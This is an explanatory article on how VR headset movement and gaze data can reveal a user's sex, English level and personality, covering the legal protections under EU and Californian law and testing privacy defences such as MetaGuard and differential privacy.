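Suppose someone uses three apps under different names. A rhythm game reveals their height and probably their sex, a virtual office shows how slowly they read English, and a social app records how they behave around strangers. Each developer has only some of this information. Anyone who gets all three recordings and recognises the same person in them can combine the guesses into one profile, and can put a real name to it if any of the accounts uses one.

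Linking recordings can also make a guess more accurate. If guesses about a person's sex from three apps are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will be right 78% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because models tend to repeat their mistakes about the same people, as in the Beat Saber survey study.

The Beat Saber result does not show that linking works this well between apps. All the recordings came from one game, and the model used information about the blocks players were trying to hit. Every player in the test was also in the training data, whereas a company tracking people across apps would often encounter people who were not in its training data. Jarin and colleagues cite two studies, one of them their own, in which researchers identified people across apps, but with far fewer users than the Beat Saber study.

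Linking errors create false profiles. At 94.33% accuracy, the model would misidentify about 3,100 of the 55,541 players. Each of their profiles could then contain another person's sex, language level and personality scores.

### Exposing someone's sex

Harassment in VR is well documented. Jarin and colleagues cite several studies of it and note that marginalised users often conceal their gender, age or body measurements, including through their choice of avatar, to avoid harm. In experiments, models have inferred sex from headset data, with accuracies that vary widely between studies. Harassers may use such models to find targets, but this is still a projection.

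A harasser in a voice chat rarely needs motion data to infer a person's sex, since most voices reveal it more reliably than movements do. People who already hide their voice, for example by staying muted or using a voice changer, have the most to lose from inference based on motion. Some of them are transgender, and a correct guess about their body could reveal something they have told nobody in the app.

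Wrong guesses can hurt people too. In a game with few women, most of the players a model flags as women could be men, who might then receive abuse meant for women. If an app used movement to decide who could enter a women-only room, it would turn away some tall women and admit some short men.

### Sorting people by language level

An employer could give applicants a task in a headset and estimate their English proficiency from their eye movements as they read the instructions. An applicant with dyslexia who speaks perfect English could then be rejected because the system rated their English as weak. This harm is hypothetical. The experimental evidence comes mainly from laboratory eye trackers, and the predictions are too rough to rank individuals fairly.

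Officials can harm people by relying on automated judgements about language tests, as happened in a British case involving voice recordings. In 2014, after the BBC exposed cheating at some British test centres, the testing company ETS used voice recognition, followed by human checks, to look for people who had taken tests for others. It classified 58% of about 58,000 tests as invalid, and the Home Office cancelled visas on that basis. Many of those accused had cheated, but others later won their cases. The National Audit Office concluded in 2019 that the Home Office had not done enough to protect people who had not cheated.

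The software was used to identify who had spoken, not to assess how well they spoke. But a migrant whose English a model wrongly rated as poor would face a similar problem, because it is hard to dispute a score without access to the data and method behind it.

### Tailoring persuasion to personality

Advertisers can already adapt messages to personality. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues showed Facebook users advertisements written for extraverts or introverts, or for people high or low in openness. They inferred these traits from the pages users had liked. Advertisements that matched the user's trait produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

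Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's software had helped choose who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in more than personality. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. The study also used no headsets, so the use of movement data for this purpose is a projection.

A simple calculation shows how much a weak personality guess could be worth to an advertiser. Suppose half of the users are extraverts, and that m is the purchase rate when the advertisement fits the person and u is the rate when it does not. If the model is right with probability a, then compared with choosing advertisements at random:

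gain = (a − 1/2) × (m − u)

If m is three purchases per thousand people and u is two, 63% accuracy, which is about what the largest VR personality study implies, gives a gain of 0.13 purchases per thousand. That is about a quarter of the gain from perfect knowledge and too small for any one person to notice, but among a million people it would mean 130 extra purchases.

Headsets might make some kinds of persuasion stronger. Jarin and colleagues describe a hypothetical threat in which an advertiser infers that someone is afraid of heights and shows them a virtual fall from a building. If the advertiser guesses wrong, the target sees a dull advertisement, but a wrong guess about conscientiousness in a job interview could do an applicant much more harm.

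### Is any company doing this?

None of these studies and audits found a company inferring sex, language level or personality from headset movement. This is only weak reassurance, because the inference would take place on a company's own servers, where an audit of apps could not detect it.

Counts (2023), in *A.I. can use VR headset data to predict users' personal data*, reported that Meta was using machine learning to fill gaps in what it knew about people, but that it was unclear whether it used headset data to do so. Meta had said in 2021 that it would not target advertisements using data processed and stored on the device, such as images of hands. When Bloomberg asked for more detail in 2023, the company pointed to its general safety pages.

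A large platform may have little reason to guess sex from movement. Jarin and colleagues note that Meta already lets advertisers on its VR platform target users by age, gender and location. A company without such account data has more reason to use the technique. Companies also have more reason to infer personality than sex, because few people state their personality in a profile.

Companies make sensitive inferences, including about health, from other kinds of data. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) cites a 2012 report that the American retailer Target was identifying pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins.

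### Which attributes the law protects

European and Californian law give extra protection to certain categories of personal data, but these categories mostly exclude sex, language level and personality.

| Rule | Sex | Second-language level | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special category under the EU's GDPR | No | No, unless it reveals ethnic origin | No, unless it reveals a health condition |
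| Sensitive personal information in California | No | No, unless it reveals ethnic origin | No, unless it reveals a health condition |
| Personal information in California | Yes | Yes, if inferred for a profile | Yes, if inferred for a profile |
| EU AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

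The EU's Court of Justice reads that list broadly. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could fall under Article 9, because the name could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a guess that someone's first language is Kurdish could reveal ethnic origin, but a guess that their English is at level B1 would not. A neuroticism score could become health data if a company treated it as a sign of an anxiety disorder.

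A guess can count as sensitive data even if it is uncertain or wrong. In 2024 the court treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

Data outside the special categories still have some protection. A company needs a legal basis for using them, must collect no more than its purpose requires, and must let people object to profiling for direct marketing. In January 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a French rail company did not need to know whether customers were "Mr" or "Ms" to sell them tickets. A game developer would find it at least as hard to show that it needs to guess a player's sex.

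California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) deals with inferences more directly, because its definition of personal information includes those used to build a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends", abilities and aptitudes. That wording fits personality and language level well. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see such inferences, even if the business generated them itself.

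The CCPA treats biometric information as sensitive only when a business processes it to identify someone uniquely. Jarin and colleagues argue that abstracted headset data meet the law's definition of biometric information, which mentions gait patterns, and should therefore count as sensitive. But a company that guesses the sex of an unnamed player could argue that the extra protection does not apply.

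Neither law is likely to cover a player who films another player's avatar, guesses a trait such as sex from the footage and keeps the guess private. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and the CCPA covers only businesses, mostly large ones or those that handle a lot of personal data.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has rules for biometric categorisation, the use of AI to sort people by their biometric data. Its introductory text gives sex, language and "behavioural or personality traits" as example categories. Its definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics and, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data can identify someone, so it probably covers headset movement data.

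The Act's ban is much narrower than this definition. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This ban does not cover systems that infer sex, language level or personality.

Other rules in the Act may still apply. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use biometric categorisation have had to tell the people exposed to it, except in some law enforcement cases. The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is used to choose job applicants or to help officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications. A headset test that sorted applicants by language level or personality would usually be high-risk because of its purpose, whatever data it used. Its developer would have to manage risks, document the system, meet accuracy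 standards and provide for human oversight.

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education has applied since February 2025. It covers a system that infers anger from an employee's face, but not one that infers introversion.

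### Can "sensitive data" survive inference?

Solove, an American privacy scholar, argued in October 2026 that AI inference undermines privacy law in two ways. Most privacy laws rely on notice and choice, under which companies tell people what data they collect and people decide whether to agree. People who agree to share those data have not agreed to disclose the further facts a company can infer from them. Many laws also reserve their strongest protection for sensitive data. If AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, Solove argues, it becomes almost impossible to decide which data are sensitive.

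This leaves lawmakers with two bad options. If they ignore inferences, a company can avoid the rules by inferring sensitive information it isn't allowed to ask for. If they instead treat all data that could reveal something sensitive as sensitive, the strict rules apply to almost all data, including shopping lists and headset positions.

Headsets illustrate the first problem. A wearer can't play without sharing the position of their head, and agreeing to this for the sake of the game is hardly a decision to reveal their sex. Under the GDPR, consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and the others also limit what a company may do. Consent is therefore a smaller part of European law than Solove suggests when he writes that the GDPR requires people to opt in.

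Some of Solove's evidence also makes inference look more accurate than it is. He writes that researchers used Facebook likes to identify people's race correctly 95% of the time and their political party 85% of the time. These figures match the results of a 2013 study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, who reported them as AUCs. An AUC measures how well a model ranks people, so a value of 0.95 does not mean that the model classifies 95% of them correctly.

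One reply to Solove is that the law can regulate the act of inferring instead of the input data. The AI Act's ban already does this, since it applies when someone uses a recording to infer a prohibited attribute, whether or not the recording looks sensitive. Similarly, under California's law, the right to limit the use of sensitive information does not apply when a business does not intend to infer characteristics from it.

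*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) developed this approach further. It proposed that, before drawing a high-risk inference, a company should have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the method is statistically reliable. Under such a rule, an employer could not justify a personality score by citing a model that had been right about 11 of 13 people.

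This would avoid classifying every headset position as sensitive, and it would cover weak and wrong guesses, which a list of sensitive data types does not handle well. But regulators would still have to find out that a company had made the inference, which is hardest when the company obtained the data in a way that leaves few traces, such as downloading a public recording.

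## Ways to keep attributes out of the data

A defense against attribute inference has to remove the information that reveals the attribute but keep enough movement data for the app to work. This is difficult when the inference and the app depend on the same measurement, such as head position.

### What the protections change

The simplest protection is to withhold a sensor's data from apps, as Apple does with gaze on the Vision Pro. However, apps then lose features that need the data, such as avatars that make eye contact.

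A headset can instead report only events or summaries. The app then receives the wearer's button selection or average fixation length, but not where the eyes went in between. But summaries can still reveal a lot. In the reading studies, six simple averages predicted English test scores almost as well as much more detailed gaze features.

Software can hide body size by scaling each wearer's position data so that everyone's head is at 170 cm when they stand, which makes headset height useless for guessing sex. Rescaling does not remove movement style. *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024) shows a woman's movement transferred to a man's larger skeleton, and the result looks like a man imitating her.

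Designers can also add random noise to a measurement, so that an observer sees a plausible but wrong value. They can calibrate the noise to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

The most thorough approach re-synthesises the movement with a neural network. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) describes a network that takes head and hand movement and random noise as input and produces new movement. During training, one model estimates whether the old and new movements show the same action, and another estimates whether they come from the same user. The network learns to produce movement that shows the same action but appears to come from a different user.

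A protection can hide something from the device maker only if it acts before the sensors record anything. Of the 50 defence papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, only three describe such protections, for example shoes that change the wearer's gait. Another 27 cover changes to the live stream, and 20 cover changes to stored recordings.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the usual way to calibrate noise. Suppose a program M takes a person's true height and reports a randomly altered one. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two true heights x and y and any set S of possible reports:

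Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely a report can be for one person than for another. At ε = 1 the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and at ε = 5 by a factor of at most 148. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

The formula also limits what anyone can conclude about sex from the reported height. An observer who starts with even odds can become at most 73% certain at ε = 1, but 99% certain at ε = 5.

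The guarantee weakens with every further release, because the ε values add up. Three sessions with fresh noise at ε = 1 give a combined guarantee of ε = 3 if an observer can tell that they belong to the same person.

### Adding noise to height

Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song (2022), in *Going Incognito in the Metaverse*, built this kind of protection into MetaGuard, an add-on for VR apps. It treats heights as lying between 149.6 and 182.6 cm, a range of 33 cm, and moves anyone outside that range to the nearest limit. It then draws noise from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are the most likely and larger ones become steadily rarer. The spread of the noise is:

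scale = range / ε

At the strongest setting, ε = 1, the scale is 33 cm. If a draw would take the reported height outside the range, MetaGuard draws again.

The third column of the table shows how this affects a guess of sex in the earlier example, where men are on average 14 cm taller than women. It gives the calculated accuracy of the best height cut-off for equal numbers of men and women, assuming the attacker knows about the noise and adjusts the cut-off. The fourth column gives the accuracy Nair and colleagues measured when they tried to estimate the escape-room players' heights to within 5 cm.

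| MetaGuard setting | Noise scale | Sex guessed from height | Height guessed within 5 cm | Average change for someone 166 cm tall | Average change for someone 182.6 cm tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | 84% | 70% | None | None |
| Low (ε = 5) | 6.6 cm | 73% | 53% | 5 cm | 6 cm |
| Medium (ε = 3) | 11 cm | 66% | 45% | 6 cm | 9 cm |
| High (ε = 1) | 33 cm | 56% | 33% | 8 cm | 14 cm |

The strongest setting removes most of height's usefulness for inferring sex, while the weakest leaves about two-thirds of its advantage over random guessing.

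These figures apply to one reported height. If MetaGuard drew new noise for every reading, an attacker could average the readings to estimate the true height. With noise on a scale of 33 cm, the average of ten minutes of readings at 72 per second would typically be off by only about 2 mm. MetaGuard therefore uses one false height for the whole session. By default, it draws a new one for the next session so that nobody can link the two sessions by height. But an app that knows the user's account can link them anyway and average the false heights. Users can choose to keep the same false height permanently, which prevents averaging but makes them easier to recognise.

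Besides height, MetaGuard adds separate noise to wingspan, the distance between the pupils and several other attributes, and an attacker can combine them. The ε values for the eight attributes it protects with differential privacy add up to about 5 at the strongest setting and 31 at the weakest, where the formula guarantees almost no privacy.

### Reach and comfort

A false height has to stay plausible when the wearer moves. To report a 162 cm woman as 174 cm, MetaGuard multiplies her head height by 174/162, so the error shrinks as her head gets lower. Adding 12 cm to every reading would reveal the offset when she lay flat, because her head would appear 12 cm above the floor.

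MetaGuard raises a user's controllers by the same distance as her head, which keeps her hands in the right place relative to her eyes but too high relative to the floor. If she crouches until her head is at 81 cm, MetaGuard raises her head and hands by 6 cm, so her virtual hand stops 6 cm above the virtual floor when her real hand touches the real floor.

The protection for wingspan works similarly. When a user's hands touch, her virtual hands touch too, and the error grows as she stretches out her arms. Nair and colleagues give an average offset of 4.5 cm at the medium setting and argue that users can easily adapt. Their published settings imply an average of at least 8 cm for the whole wingspan, so the 4.5 cm may be for each arm. They suggest that users may want to turn this protection off for games like Beat Saber.

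Hiding which hand someone prefers is more awkward. MetaGuard sometimes mirrors the whole virtual world, which also makes all the text read backwards.

There is little evidence that people would accept these changes. Nair and colleagues chose the noise levels after trying three apps themselves. Ibragimov and colleagues found that only 10 of the 30 papers on protections that act during use included a user study.

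In *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, Ibragimov and Ragan (2026) showed 286 people Beat Saber recordings altered by between 1 and 11 cm. The alteration was random jitter, smoothing or a lower frame rate, and each person saw only one kind. Their ratings of the altered movement, such as how inaccurate or delayed it looked, explained their willingness to share it much better than the distance in centimetres did. An average offset is therefore a poor measure of comfort. The participants only watched recordings, though, so the study can't show how it feels to play with altered movement.

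In competitive games, a protection that lengthens a player's reach could also help them cheat. Ibragimov and Ragan suggest that a leaderboard check the score against the original recording and publish only an altered copy. Players would then have to trust the leaderboard with the original.

### Tests on guesses of sex

Most defence papers don't test attribute inference. In the review, 42 of the 50 papers dealt with recognising people and only 6 with demographics.

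Nair and colleagues tested MetaGuard by replaying the recordings of the 30 escape-room players with its protection switched on. At the weakest setting, the accuracy of inferring gender fell by 23.5 percentage points. If it started at the original study's 100%, it ended at 76.5%, slightly below the 80% that an attacker could get by always guessing "man".

This result tells us less about movement than it seems to, because the original guess relied mainly on voice and MetaGuard also changes the pitch of the voice. The researchers chose the amount of pitch noise to reduce gender inference by roughly 25%, 50% and 75% at the three settings, so the drop at the weakest setting is close to the one they designed for.

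Pushing an attack's accuracy below the majority baseline adds no privacy. At its strongest setting, MetaGuard cut the accuracy of inferring handedness from 97% to 57.5%, but always guessing "right-handed" would still score 97%, so the protection can only hide which few players are left-handed.

Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues tested adding noise to eye-tracking data in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*. Twenty people, half of them women, read a comic, an online newspaper and a textbook in VR for about ten minutes each. The researchers calculated 52 features from every 30 seconds of eye movement and added noise to these features. They advise against adding noise to the raw gaze data, because an attacker could remove it by smoothing.

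The researchers tested each gender model on a person whose data it had not been trained on. When the training data contained the same kind of noise as the test data, accuracy began to fall once ε was below 30 and was close to the chance level of 54% at ε = 15. To measure how much the noise reduced the data's usefulness, they had another model predict which of the three documents the person was reading. At ε = 15, it was right about 55% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When they trained the models on clean data instead, the gender model was already below chance at ε = 20, while the document model was right about 70% of the time.

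The test is unusual in covering both an attacker who has adapted to the noise and one who has not. Its evidence for privacy is the measured drop in accuracy, not the mathematical guarantee. That guarantee is very weak at ε = 15, where the formula allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than three million. The measured accuracy is also imprecise because the test had only 20 people. If a model is right about 11 of them, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%.

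*Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking* (2022) reports further tests on the same data, using three families of differential privacy methods and four kinds of classifier. Accuracy for gender ranged from 27% to 54%, even with ε as high as 48. The lowest scores are not reassuring, because an attacker who notices that a model is reliably wrong 73% of the time can reverse its answers and be right 73% of the time. Scores that low can also be an artefact of testing on very few people.

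### Hiding the person but not the sex

Several newer methods aim mainly to stop identification. Pantomime (Hanisch, Todt and Strufe, 2026) re-synthesises full-body movement with large motion models so that it still looks natural. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pantomime reduced identification accuracy to 10%. According to the review, Pantomime's evaluation included 162 people. If the attacker had to choose among all of them, random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so 10% would still be a considerable leak.

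A defence can also do very well in an identification test without hiding people's sex at all. Suppose a method made all women move one way and all men another. In a group of 20 women and 20 men, an attacker would know everyone's sex but could only guess which of 20 people each one was. Identification accuracy would be 5%, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among all 40.

The review lists three other recent methods. PrivateXR (2025, evaluated on 94 people) uses explainable AI to estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's guess, then uses those estimates to guide differential privacy. Ahmed, Hassan and colleagues (2026, 36 people) obscure selected eye-tracking features, aiming to hide the "who" and preserve the "what". Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues (2026, 445 people) combine protections for gaze and body movement. The review does not compare how much these methods reduce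 attack accuracy. According to the review, differences in group size and in the attacker's knowledge make such comparisons unreliable.

### Attackers who adapt

An attack model trained on ordinary recordings may fail on protected ones only because they differ from its training data, even if they still contain the personal information. An attacker who knows which protection is in use (an adaptive adversary) can run labelled recordings through the same software and train a new model on the results.

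Carr and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their method, MIRAGE, uses a neural network to adjust the position of each joint in a moving skeleton as the data arrive. They tried to identify 40 people in camera recordings of everyday actions:

| Attacker | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.5% |
| Model trained and tested on unprotected data | 75.4% |
| Same kind of model, unaware of the protection | 10.4% |
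| Same kind of model, retrained on protected data | 43.4% |
| Strongest retrained model | 49.3% |

The unaware model made less than a quarter as many correct identifications as the same kind of model did after retraining, so testing it alone would have overstated the protection. The protection also reduced the accuracy of action-recognition software from 89% to 37%, but retraining raised it to 84%. Both kinds of model had performed poorly mostly because the data was unfamiliar.

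Carr and colleagues did not test attribute inference, but inferring sex takes an attacker even less preparation than identifying people. The attacker needs recordings only of other people whose sex they know, not of the target.

Few researchers test a protection against both attackers who are unaware of it and attackers who adapt to it. Of the 50 papers in the review, 5 did both, 26 tested only against unaware attackers, 11 only against adaptive ones, and 8 against neither.

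### Switching to another sensor

An attacker can also avoid a protection by using a sensor it does not cover. Aziz and Komogortsev (2024), in *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data*, tested this with recordings of 38 people exploring virtual scenes. To protect the data, they averaged gaze over 1.2 seconds and added noise based on MetaGuard's to head and hand data. They trained a new model for each combination.

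| Data available to the attacker | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Gaze, unprotected | 62.5% |
| Gaze, protected | 10% |
| Head, unprotected | 60% |
| Head, protected | 39% |
| Gaze protected, head unprotected | 70% |
| Gaze, head and hands, all unprotected | 75% |
| Gaze, head and hands, all protected | 41% |

Protecting gaze data worked very well when the attacker had only gaze data, but made no visible difference when the attacker also had head data. The reported chance level is 2.6%, or one in 38, but each model was tested on only nine or ten people, so chance was probably nearer 10%. Protected gaze may therefore have revealed nothing useful about identity. With groups this small, the difference between 62.5% and 70% is probably noise.

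The noise on hand positions did not reduce identification from hands alone, which was 42.5% without the noise and 54% with it. Aziz and Komogortsev suggest that MetaGuard hides body measurements but leaves short movement habits intact, and that their model had learned those habits.

These tests were about identity, but the same approach should be even easier for sex, because gaze was a weak clue to sex and the headset's height is a strong one. Adding noise to gaze but not to head position protects the less useful measurement. MetaGuard has the opposite gap, since it does not cover eye tracking.

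### Language level and personality

None of the defence tests described here measured second-language level or personality. Steil and colleagues gave their participants a Big Five questionnaire but used only gender in their analysis. The review has no separate category for either attribute, so it doesn't show whether any of the other papers measured them.

Averaging gaze over 1.2 seconds blends four or five typical fixations, so it would probably hide how long a reader spends on each word. It would not hide reading speed, which provided most of the information about English level in ordinary reading. An app can also measure reading speed without gaze data.

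For personality, the gap is probably wider. In the virtual office, the models used participants' choices as well as their gaze, and on the virtual ice, the relevant signal was how long people hesitated before moving on. Changing someone's apparent height or arm length would not affect these signals. To hide them, software would have to change what the person did or when they did it, and most games could not work if it did.
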